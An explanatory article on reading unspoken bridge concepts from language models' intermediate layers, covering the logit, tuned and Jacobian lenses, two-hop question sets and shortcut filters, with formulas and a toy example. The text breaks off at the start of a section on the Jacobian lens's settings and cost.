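# Recovering unspoken bridge concepts from a language model's intermediate layers

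## Two-hop questions and reading a model's layers as words

A two-hop question requires chaining two facts, where the answer to the first is the subject of the second. The question can be written as a sentence to finish, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Finishing this one requires knowing that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, but the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The unspoken concept that links the two facts is called the bridge concept, or the bridge entity when it is a named thing such as a singer or a city.

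Large language models can often answer questions like this without writing out any steps, but their output does not show whether they represent "spider" before producing "8". To find out, researchers try to turn the numbers a model computes at its intermediate layers back into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with the spider question on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found "spider" at intermediate layers.

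In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) define two-hop prompts more formally. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and treat the relation as a function from subject to object. The singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula, so mother(singer(Superstition)) = Lula. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" is then a two-hop prompt. The matching one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", has the same answer but requires recalling one fewer fact. The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" is a descriptive mention of the bridge entity because it refers to Stevie Wonder without naming him. In the spider question, the descriptive mention is "the animal that spins webs". Yang and colleagues require each relation to have a single object, or at least a best-known one. The spider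 question meets only the looser requirement, since some caterpillars also spin webs.

### What a model keeps between its layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

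At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in that version of GPT-2). This vector is the residual stream. It starts out encoding little more than the token at that position. Each layer then reads it, computes an update and adds the update back in. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, which is how anything about "webs" can reach the word "is" at the end of the spider question. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen there. Because every layer only adds, the vector after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in full:

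h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself.

To make a prediction, the model first rescales the last layer's vector to a standard size, a step called the final normalisation. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector, so the score is large when the two point the same way. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

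The normalisation hardly complicates the ranking of tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the form that many recent models use: norm(h) = Γh / r(h), where Γ multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and r(h) is the overall size of the vector. A token w with row u_w therefore gets the score ⟨Γu_w, h⟩ / r(h). The divisor is the same for every token, so it cannot change their order. Each token, such as "spider", has one fixed direction, Γu_w, whether or not the model is about to say it. The ranking depends only on how strongly h points along each of these directions.

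### The logit lens

Nothing prevents anyone from applying those last two operations early. Take the vector h from an intermediate layer, skip all the layers after it, and compute

softmax(W_U norm(h))

This is the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before softmax). It produces a readout, which ranks the whole vocabulary for one layer at one position. The top-ranked token is the one the model would favour if that layer were its last.

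Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the assumption behind the logit lens explicit. The model's actual output is W_U norm(h + all later updates), and the logit lens sets the later updates to zero. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating the remaining layers as the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. No real model's remaining layers are the identity, since they would then be useless. Using the lens therefore assumes that they leave the directions for words roughly where they were.

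The method goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). Nostalgebraist ran GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3 and printed the top token at every other layer. The earliest layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. Later guesses were better, and by the middle of the network the eventual output usually ranked near the top. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" before the model settled on a comma, where the text had "billion".

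These are all guesses at the next token, which is what nostalgebraist wanted to see. Reading a bridge concept uses the same formula for a different purpose. "Spider" is a poor continuation of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", so a high rank for it at a middle layer suggests that the vector contains something about spiders that points along the direction for the word, rather than a draft of the output. Later layers then have to remove or outweigh it, or the model would output "spider" instead of "8".

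*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At lower layers the lens gave fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is one hand-picked prompt on one model, and the person reading the lists knew which word to look for, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often the method works.

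### Why the bridge might be readable, and why it might not

Suppose a model does answer the spider question in two steps. Some layer works out that the animal is a spider, and some later layer looks up the number of legs. The later layer can receive the first result only through the residual stream, so something that represents "spider" must be in the stream at some position between the two layers. Elhage and colleagues add that information written by a layer persists until another layer deletes it, so there should be a range of layers in which to look for "spider".

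A model could store a concept in a form that doesn't resemble the word for it. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. No information is lost, but the logit lens would return gibberish. This is unlikely in real transformers for two reasons. Each layer adds an update to its input, so it can leave the vector unchanged by adding nothing. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep a direction's meaning stable from one layer to the next. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a further reason, which is that a common format lets one layer write an intermediate result once for many later processes to read. These are reasons to expect that concepts will tend to be legible, but they don't guarantee it for a given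 concept in a given model.

In some models, the intermediate layers plainly do not use the same format as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the hidden vectors drift apart as the distance between layers grows, often with a sharp change at the very end, so applying the unembedding to earlier layers may give misleading results. The logit lens, which does this, failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. On BLOOM and on OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Models also have room to store information in other formats. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding mostly interacts with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for content that barely affects the lens's output. Two later methods,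 the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, try to correct for the change of format by first mapping the intermediate vector towards the last layer's format.

The same mismatch can produce false hits. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's average distribution over tokens differs from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure between a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. The lens systematically gives some words more probability than the model does, so a word can rank high for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

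A model can also represent a concept at a different token position from the one being examined. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at that position the word ranked low in the lens output until the very last layers. At the word's first occurrence, it stayed easily readable throughout the layers. The model had apparently kept the word there and retrieved it only in the late layers.

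A readout ranks single tokens, which is a problem for names like "Stevie Wonder" that take several. Yang and colleagues score only the first token of the name, which Stevie Nicks would share, but they judged this proxy reasonable after running a control experiment. Phrases can also be split across entries. Gurnee and colleagues report that "prompt injection" appears in their readouts as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together.

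Finally, the model may not have used a bridge concept at all. Plenty of text mentions webs, legs and the number eight close together, so a model could take a shortcut and associate the first two with the third without representing a spider. Yang and colleagues expect models to combine several routes, from shallow matching of words that tend to occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. If a model took only the shortcut, a readout without "spider" is correct, but it looks the same as the readout of a model that computed "spider" and stored it in a format the lens cannot read.

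### Readable, used, and reasoned in two steps

When "spider" is the top word in a readout, concluding that the model identified the animal and then determined its number of legs requires separate evidence for each of three claims.

A readout directly supports only the claim that **the concept can be read**. Barez and colleagues discuss the same limit for probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. The information may also be present when a probe fails to detect it.

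To show that the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes with it. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they swapped "spider" for "ant" and the answer went from 8 to 6. Another of their experiments shows why the readout alone is not enough evidence. They gave the model passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and set four kinds of task: continue the passage, say whether it switches language partway, name the language, or answer a question that depends on it, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model's answer to the author question changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must have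 relied on some other representation of the language to continue the passage, not the one that appeared in the readouts.

Interventions can also miss information that a model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that removing the information may leave the output unchanged because a redundant copy or another pathway takes over.

**The model reasons in two steps.** This claim means that the model first works out the bridge and then uses it to find the second fact. If so, the model uses the bridge, but the bridge may still be unreadable, since the model could do both steps in a format that no lens decodes. A model could also use the bridge without reasoning in two steps. For example, "spider" might only add weight to an "8" that a shortcut had already produced.

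Yang and colleagues tested the hops separately on LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. For the first hop, they checked whether changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" raised the score of "Stevie Wonder" inside the model. It did for about 70% of such changes. For the second, they raised that score and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. It did in about 60% of cases. Both happened together about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is not strong evidence for a chain, because on these rounded averages the two hops would coincide about 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) if they were independent. Results varied widely across question types, and for up to 23% of the types both hops worked together in more than 80% of cases.

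The order in which a model resolves the hops is harder still to establish. If it resolved them one after another, each entity should become readable no earlier than the one it depends on. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested this on questions with up to four hops. Bridge entities were readable at the last token, but the final answer was readable there more often, and frequently at a layer no later than the one where the bridge entities first became readable at the subject of the question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity in every setting. This is evidence against the idea that each hop has its own stretch of layers, but it does not quite refute it, because a lens may not first detect a concept at the layer where the model first computed it.

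## Choosing questions with a known middle step

To score a readout, a researcher has to know in advance which word it should contain. Most question sets come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Any two triples that share an entity form a chain:

(e1, r1, e2), (e2, r2, e3)

Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, the question set for their LLaMA-2 experiments, from chains of two facts, such as (Ubik, author, Philip K. Dick) and (Philip K. Dick, birth city, Chicago). In this chain, Ubik is the subject of the question, Philip K. Dick is the bridge entity and Chicago is the answer. The researchers wrote one template for the descriptive mention, "the author of the novel …", and another for the rest of the prompt, "… was born in the city of". Together these give "The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of". Putting "Philip K. Dick"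 into the second template gives the matching one-hop prompt. The same two templates produce more than 3,000 questions about other novels.

Each relation must have a single object, which rules out a person's children, for example. The answer also shouldn't change after the model's training ends. TwoHopFact does include presidents and chief executives, but uses those in office on 1 January 2022.

The model also has to know both facts. If it does not know who wrote *Ubik*, a readout without "Philip" is no evidence against the lens. Researchers therefore test each fact in a separate prompt, which can rule out a large part of a question set. *Layer-Order Inversion* ran this test on MQuAKE, a set with chains of up to four facts. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, failed both the full question and at least one of its single facts in 1,627 of 2,877 cases. Llama 3 8B did so in 920 of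 3,428. These totals exclude questions that a model answers correctly while failing one of the single facts. In those cases the model is unlikely to have followed the chain, unless the wording of the single-fact question caused the failure.

The bridge must not appear in the prompt, and it should be distinct from the answer. TwoHopFact excludes chains where the subject and the bridge are the same entity, but other problems remain. In "The university founded by John Wilson has its headquarters in the city of", the bridge is the University of Mumbai and the answer is Mumbai, so "Mumbai" in a readout could stand for either. Scoring the first word of the bridge's name doesn't help, because that word, "University", is already in the prompt. In "The president of Somalia was born in the country of", the prompt contains the answer, so a model can get it right by copying.

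It also helps if the bridge has a one-token name, such as "spider", because a readout ranks single tokens. Preferring such bridges excludes most people and organisations, so the results may not apply to them.

### How a model can skip the bridge

A question can pass all of these checks and still have a shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that refers to the year Scarlett Johansson was born and ends "the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". The intended route goes from Johansson to 1984 and from 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, and a model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" could produce the answer from that association alone, which is a subject-object shortcut. The model could also ignore Johansson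 and complete "the country of" with a country that often follows those words, which is a relation-object shortcut. If she had been born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games, a model relying on either shortcut would probably still answer "United States".

Sometimes part of a name lets a model answer with little need for the middle step. Consider a question about the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located. The word "Washington" indicates the country, and it probably also appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in many texts, so the model hardly needs to work out the country before answering.

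The easiest way to detect a shortcut is to delete part of the prompt and see whether the model still gets the answer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hopping Too Late* with 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they tested the prompt without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. They had to repeat the test for every model because each may have learned different associations. The test removed between 10% and 14% of the questions.

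This filter can discard questions it should keep and keep questions it should discard. "The spouse of Imagine is" is a strange sentence, and a model might interpret it by retrieving John Lennon, in which case the filter discards a question that does go through the bridge. The strangeness might also suppress a direct association that the full prompt would trigger, in which case the filter keeps a question the model can answer by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues write that Biran and colleagues overlooked subject-object shortcuts. That isn't quite fair, because deleting the relation is meant to catch these shortcuts, although it tests for them only indirectly.

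Searching the training text is a more direct way to check for possible shortcuts. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus, for the subjects and answers of an older question set called Compositional Celebrities. For 85% of the questions, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document. A model could learn a shortcut from one such document, though the overlap doesn't prove that it did. A right answer on such a set is therefore weak evidence of two-step reasoning.

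### What the main question sets can test

The same group built SOCRATES, a question set designed to exclude shortcuts. It is much smaller than TwoHopFact or Biran and colleagues' set, and its filters are far stricter.

| Question set | Size | Facts in a chain | Check on what the model knows | Filter for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoHopFact | 45,595 prompts of 52 types | 2 | None during construction, but every prompt has a one-hop counterpart | Removes only chains whose subject is the bridge |
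| Biran and colleagues | 82,020 questions | 2 | First fact for correct answers, both facts for wrong ones | Deletes the subject or the first relation |
| MQuAKE, as sorted in *Layer-Order Inversion* | 2,877 questions for GPT-J, 3,428 for Llama 3 8B | 2 to 4 | Every fact | None in the sorting |
| SOCRATES | 7,232 questions of 17 types | 2 | Both facts | Searches 4.8 billion documents, then deletes parts of the prompt |

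TwoHopFact covers the widest range of relations, from the mothers of singers to the stock exchanges of game developers. No single bridge entity makes up more than 15% of any type, so a lens that always favours one famous name would score badly. The set suits first-hop tests, such as swapping "Thriller" for "Superstition", which don't require the model to answer correctly. But when a model answers correctly, TwoHopFact doesn't rule out shortcuts.

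To compare successes with failures, Biran and colleagues sampled the filtered questions for each model, balancing the types of bridge. Each sample had between 172 and 656 questions that the model answered correctly and between 202 and 595 that it got wrong. They kept a wrong answer only if the model knew both facts separately, so their set can help explain why a model fails to combine facts it knows. For correct answers, they checked that the model could complete "The performer of Imagine is" but did not check whether it could complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". A model that fails the second prompt and still answers the two-hop question may have reached "Yoko Ono" some other way.

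Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE in 2023 to test edits to a model's knowledge. It is the only one of the four with chains longer than two facts, and it lists every intermediate fact, so researchers can look for several bridges in one question. It also words each question in several ways, which makes a result less likely to depend on one template. But few long questions pass the check on what the model knows. GPT-J got everything right on only 42 four-hop questions, and Llama 3 8B on 275. Shortcuts are a particular worry here because a direct link from subject to answer could make the answer readable before any bridge, the pattern that *Layer-Order Inversion* reported.

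The Jacobian lens also comes with small question sets. A small set can show that a lens recovers the bridge concept in some cases, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often, and an even rougher one for any single kind of concept.

### Latent reasoning without shortcuts

SOCRATES starts from facts that are each well known but that few texts would state together. A chain from a novel to its main character to that character's creator doesn't qualify, because the creator is nearly always the novel's author. For questions about who hosted an event in someone's birth year, Yang and colleagues required the host country to differ from the person's country of birth and citizenship, which excludes the Johansson question. When the bridge was a country, they asked two other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess it from the name of the person or university alone, and dropped the question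 if either guessed right. This test removes questions about the University of Washington but keeps those about Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

About 100,000 questions remained. Yang and colleagues then searched six public training corpora and removed every question whose subject and answer appear in the same document under any of their names. This left about 32,000. Questions about years far outnumbered all others, so they kept only a sample of the year questions. They also dropped questions in which one of the three names contains another, and ended up with 7,232 questions.

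Two more filters apply to each model separately. The first, which follows Biran and colleagues, removes questions that the model still answers correctly when parts of the prompt are deleted. For example, the Johansson question is dropped if the model still gives "United States" when "the person" replaces her name. The second removes answers that list several candidates or state the bridge first, such as "1984, United States". A model that writes "1984" has done the first step in its output, where it can be read without a lens.

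The success rate, which Yang and colleagues call latent composability, is then

(questions where the model gets both facts and the two-hop prompt right) / (questions where it gets both facts right)

They tested 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The two best performed as follows:

| Bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |
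| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall rates are low mostly because SOCRATES has 6,975 questions with a year as the bridge and only 166 with a country. The search for shared documents removed most of the country questions. If the proportions had been reversed, the same models would have looked excellent at latent reasoning. The 33 city questions and 58 university questions are too few to support firm conclusions.

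The country and year questions differ in more than the type of bridge, so the data don't quite establish that models can use a country as a bridge but not a year. Of the 166 country questions, 123 ask for a national anthem. Most of the year questions ask who won a Nobel Prize or the Masters golf tournament in the year someone was born. Because a year is connected to a huge number of events and a country has only one anthem, the second hop may be harder for the year questions regardless of how the model handles the first. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries may appear in combination more often in training data, but they call this speculative, and nobody has tested it for pretraining.

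GPT-4o could usually combine the facts when it wrote out its reasoning. Its rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the kind of bridge made much less difference. Without written reasoning, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points on questions that counted for both.

Memorised links between subject and answer are unlikely to explain the high success rate for countries. The filters could have missed some of these shortcuts, because the training data of GPT-4o and Claude are secret and the six public corpora are only a stand-in. As a further check, Yang and colleagues used Google Search to remove country questions whose subject and answer appear together anywhere on the indexed web. The success rate fell by only 3% in relative terms, though only five models had at least 30 questions left. The models could still have used a different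 middle step, such as the city of Seoul instead of South Korea.

Yang and colleagues built a second set of questions with nearly the same mix of types but without the filters, and also dropped the filters on each model's answers. Success rates were on average about three times as high as with filtering. Testing a lens on unfiltered questions is therefore likely to include many right answers for which there may have been no bridge to find.

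### What the readouts added

SOCRATES measures only whether answers are right. Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, to see whether the bridge was present inside it. Patchscopes inserts an intermediate vector into a second prompt so that the model describes the vector's content in words. They took the vector at the end of the descriptive mention, for example at "born" in "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". The second prompt contained short descriptions of StarCraft, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by the placeholder "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with the one from the question, generated three continuations, and counted a success if any named the bridge.

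Mistral named the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, even among questions where it got both facts right. So the bridge is easier to read in the kind of question that models answer well. This is some evidence that the high rate for countries reflects real two-step reasoning.

The lower Patchscopes rate for years is not strong evidence that the model failed to work them out. Yang and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound, since a vector may contain the bridge in a form that the second prompt doesn't bring out. The examples in that prompt, a game, an actor and a company, lead the model to name something and describe it, which suits South Korea better than 1984. Part of the gap between countries and years could therefore come from the readout method.

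A separate experiment followed OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers have published its training data in order and 557 snapshots taken during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore check that the subject and answer of a question never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 such questions, OLMo learned both single facts without signs of guessing. At some point in training, it answered the two-hop versions of 13 of these questions correctly. In 12 of the 13, it began to do so only after it had learned both facts. The numbers are small, but a memorised link between subject and answer can't easily explain that order.

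### Telling shortcuts apart from the inside

If a model that takes a shortcut never represents the bridge, the readout itself might reveal which route it took. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, tried to build a classifier on this idea. (Yiran Yang led this study. Sohee Yang led the two that produced TwoHopFact and SOCRATES.)

The researchers first sorted each model's questions into two groups by the model's behaviour. For LLaMA-2 7B, the shortcut group contained 1,878 questions. The model still answered most of these correctly when the subject or the relations were masked. In 132, replacing words with synonyms changed the answer, which suggests that the model had memorised the sentence. The latent-reasoning group contained 328 questions. These showed no sign of a shortcut, the model knew both facts separately, and its reasoning went through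 the bridge when it was asked to write it out.

To find where to read, they used attention knockout, which stops one token position from receiving information from another over a range of layers by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject, such as "Machu Picchu", the probability of the answer fell by 40–50% at the most sensitive layers. This happened in both groups, at slightly earlier layers for shortcuts. Knockout therefore showed that the subject position matters on either route, but it did little to distinguish them.

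They then applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject and took the 1,000 highest-ranked tokens. For each entity, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words and fragments. The attribute rate (AR) is the share of the 1,000 tokens that appear among these words. If the bridge is Peru, related words count as well as "Peru" itself.

In LLaMA-2 7B, the attribute rate of the answer was about the same in both groups, at 38% for latent reasoning and 35% for shortcuts. The rate for the bridge was 58% for latent reasoning and only 5% for shortcuts. The Attribute Rate Ratio compares the two:

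ARR = log(AR of the bridge / AR of the answer)

The classifier labels a case latent reasoning if ARR is above zero, meaning that the readout contains more words related to the bridge than to the answer, and a shortcut otherwise. With the averages above, ARR is ln(58/38) ≈ 0.42 for the latent-reasoning group and ln(5/35) ≈ −1.95 for the shortcut group. Across eight models, the classifier correctly labelled 89–92% of the shortcut groups and 86–89% of the latent-reasoning groups. These results are the source of the study's figure of about 90%.

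That figure probably doesn't hold for new questions, because Yang and colleagues designed the ratio after seeing how the two groups differ and then scored it on the same groups. For LLaMA-2 7B, the groups cover 2,206 of 4,728 questions. The rest fit neither group and may well be the hardest to classify.

Even on the questions the classifier was designed for, its "latent reasoning" labels are less reliable than the 90% figure suggests. Shortcuts are far more common than latent reasoning in this data, so even a small error rate among them produces many false labels. Based on the published figures for LLaMA-2 7B, the classifier correctly labels about 288 questions as latent reasoning and mislabels about 182 shortcuts as latent reasoning, so only 61% of these labels are right.

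Only the latent-reasoning group had to pass a test of the single facts. Some questions in the shortcut group may therefore lack words related to the bridge because the model never knew the bridge, rather than because it skipped it. The classifier could partly be detecting this missing knowledge.

One of the study's experiments does support the ratio. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on questions followed directly by their answers, which should teach it shortcuts. After this training, the bridge's attribute rate in the latent-reasoning group fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate barely changed. On these averages, ARR drops from 0.42 to −0.32, so the label would correctly switch to "shortcut".

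The study's test on outside data can't settle the matter, because nobody knows which of its questions the models answered in two steps, so accuracy can't be computed. Yang and colleagues added a misleading statement to questions a model had answered correctly and an accurate one to questions it had got wrong. They found that ARR varied with whether the model then changed its answer. The paper's discussion of the results also swaps two of its four groups, the one where a model keeps its answer despite a misleading statement and the one where it changes its answer.

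## Choosing a lens

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all finish with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. They differ in what they first do to the intermediate vector h. All three fit the formula

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

where A_ℓ is a square matrix for layer ℓ and b_ℓ is a fixed vector, added whatever the prompt is. The logit lens uses the identity for A_ℓ and zero for b_ℓ. The tuned lens learns both from the model's predictions. The Jacobian lens calculates A_ℓ from derivatives and has no b_ℓ. Patchscopes doesn't fit the formula, because it inserts h into a second run of the model and takes whatever text comes out.

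### The logit lens

The logit lens has no settings and needs no training, so anyone with a model's weights can use it immediately. Each readout takes one multiplication by the unembedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, a readout at one layer and position takes about 80 million scalar multiplications, which is little compared with running the model.

The logit lens tends to miss concepts in earlier layers, where the model's format differs most from the final layer's. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question whose bridge concept is Mars and whose answer is red. Below 58% of the model's depth, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the layers above, it showed "Mars" and "red" much as the Jacobian lens did.

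The logit lens will often find a bridge concept that stays in the residual stream until fairly late, and Gurnee and colleagues call the lens very useful in practice. A miss is harder to interpret, because the concept may have been present only in the layers where the lens produces noise.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct the mismatch between formats. For each layer, they train A_ℓ and b_ℓ on ordinary text so that the readout comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

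KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_w p(w) log( p(w) / q_ℓ(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability that the full model gives to token w, and q_ℓ(w) is the probability in the readout at layer ℓ. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every token. The model's weights stay fixed during this training. With a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, each layer's map has 1,600² + 1,600 parameters, or about 2.6 million. Fitting takes fairly little compute because gradients pass only through the lens, not through the model's layers.

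The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, and its predictions came closer to that distribution than the logit lens's did. They also gave the actual next tokens substantially more probability. Belrose and colleagues then identified the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's own vectors tended to change the model's output disproportionately, so the lens relies on information that matters to the model. The lens also suits problems that concern how a prediction changes from layer to layer. For example, Belrose and colleagues used these changes to detect prompt injections, which are instructions smuggled into a model's input, often with near-perfect accuracy.

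A close match with the final prediction is a drawback when you are looking for a bridge concept. On the Mars question, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared at some layers, but lower in the list. They concluded that the tuned lens added no useful signal beyond the other two lenses. It is now mostly of historical interest for finding bridge concepts, though it is still the best of the three at predicting the model's final output.

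### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It ranks words by how much a small change to the vector at a given point would increase the model's probability of outputting them, now or later.

Take one prompt, one layer ℓ and one position t, and call the vector there h_t. Let z_t′ be the vector at position t′ at the end of the network, just before the final normalisation. Now add a small vector ε to h_t. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so the change can affect z at position t and at later positions, but not at earlier ones. For a small enough ε,

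z_t′(h_t + ε) ≈ z_t′(h_t) + (∂z_t′/∂h_t) ε

The matrix of derivatives ∂z_t′/∂h_t is called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of z_t′ changes with coordinate j of h_t.

This matrix describes only one pair of positions in one prompt. The lens uses the average over many:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂z_t′/∂h_t ], taken over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles a model's pretraining data. The result is one matrix per layer, which they then reuse for every question. The readout is

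softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

A derivative describes small changes around a point, but this last step multiplies J_ℓ by the whole vector h, as if the remaining layers were a fixed linear map with no constant term. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the Jacobian as the best linear approximation near a given point and analyses the bias that arises when the lens applies it everywhere. The scores are therefore better understood as a ranking of the words that h pushes towards than as a forecast of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that, through most of the network, the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-token predictions less well than the other two lenses did.

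Each token still has one fixed direction per layer, as it does with the logit lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the score of token w as

⟨J_ℓᵀ Γu_w, h⟩ / r(J_ℓ h)

so the direction Γu_w from the logit lens becomes J_ℓᵀ Γu_w. Someone interested only in "spider" can calculate the inner product with that one direction and skip the rest of the vocabulary. If J_ℓ is the identity, the formula is exactly that of the logit lens, which makes a quick test for a new implementation.

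### A toy case

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens, and there is no normalisation. At some layer, h = (0.2, 0.9). This layer stores "spider" along the second coordinate, and later layers swap the two coordinates, which moves "spider" to the first, where the unembedding reads it. Raising the second coordinate of h by 0.1 then raises the first coordinate of z by 0.1, and raising the first coordinate of h raises the second coordinate of z by the same amount. J is therefore the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, so Jh = (0.9, 0.2).

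| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens score | Jacobian lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| eight | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| web | (−1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.9 |

For the same vector, the logit lens ranks "eight" first, with a probability of 55% after softmax, while the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first, with 60%. In a real experiment, the logit lens result would look like evidence that the model had reached the answer without first representing "spider", when in fact the lens had decoded the vector using the wrong format.

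The toy case also shows why averaging the Jacobian over passages matters. Suppose that in nine passages out of ten, more "spider" in the vector makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point. The tenth passage contains a question about how many legs the animal has, so more "spider" makes "eight" more likely instead. The second column of the Jacobian is then (1, 0) in the nine passages and (0, 1) in the tenth, while the first column is (0, 1) in all ten. The Jacobian of the tenth passage alone gives Jh = (0, 1.1), which ranks "eight" first and gives "spider" a score of zero. The average Jacobian gives Jh = (0.81, 0.29), which ranks "spider" first.

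Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over a corpus because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that prompt. In a two-hop question, the model uses the concept to produce a different word. Averaging removes this prompt-specific part only if such uses are rare in the corpus. With the numbers above, "spider" stays first as long as fewer than about 39% of the passages contain a question about legs.

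### Why later tokens count

In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the token after "webs" is "is". Any information about spiders that the model has computed at "webs" barely affects the prediction of that token, but it does affect later output. A derivative that covered only the current position would largely miss this information, while one that includes later positions picks it up, because in other texts the same information makes the word "spider" more likely a few tokens later.

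The same applies to the last token of the question, where the next word should be "8". A vector that encodes spiders there makes "spider" likely in many possible continuations, even though it is a bad choice for the next word. The lens measures this potential effect across ordinary text and is a poor guide to what the model will do on this prompt.

The lens averages over future outputs, but the ones that matter probably come soon in most cases. Yan and colleagues break this average down into predictions that have a short horizon and involve few concepts. They report that a modified lens based on this analysis is significantly better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

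### Settings and cost

The definition leaves several choices open. Gurnee and colleagues tested five recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a mean and a median as the average.

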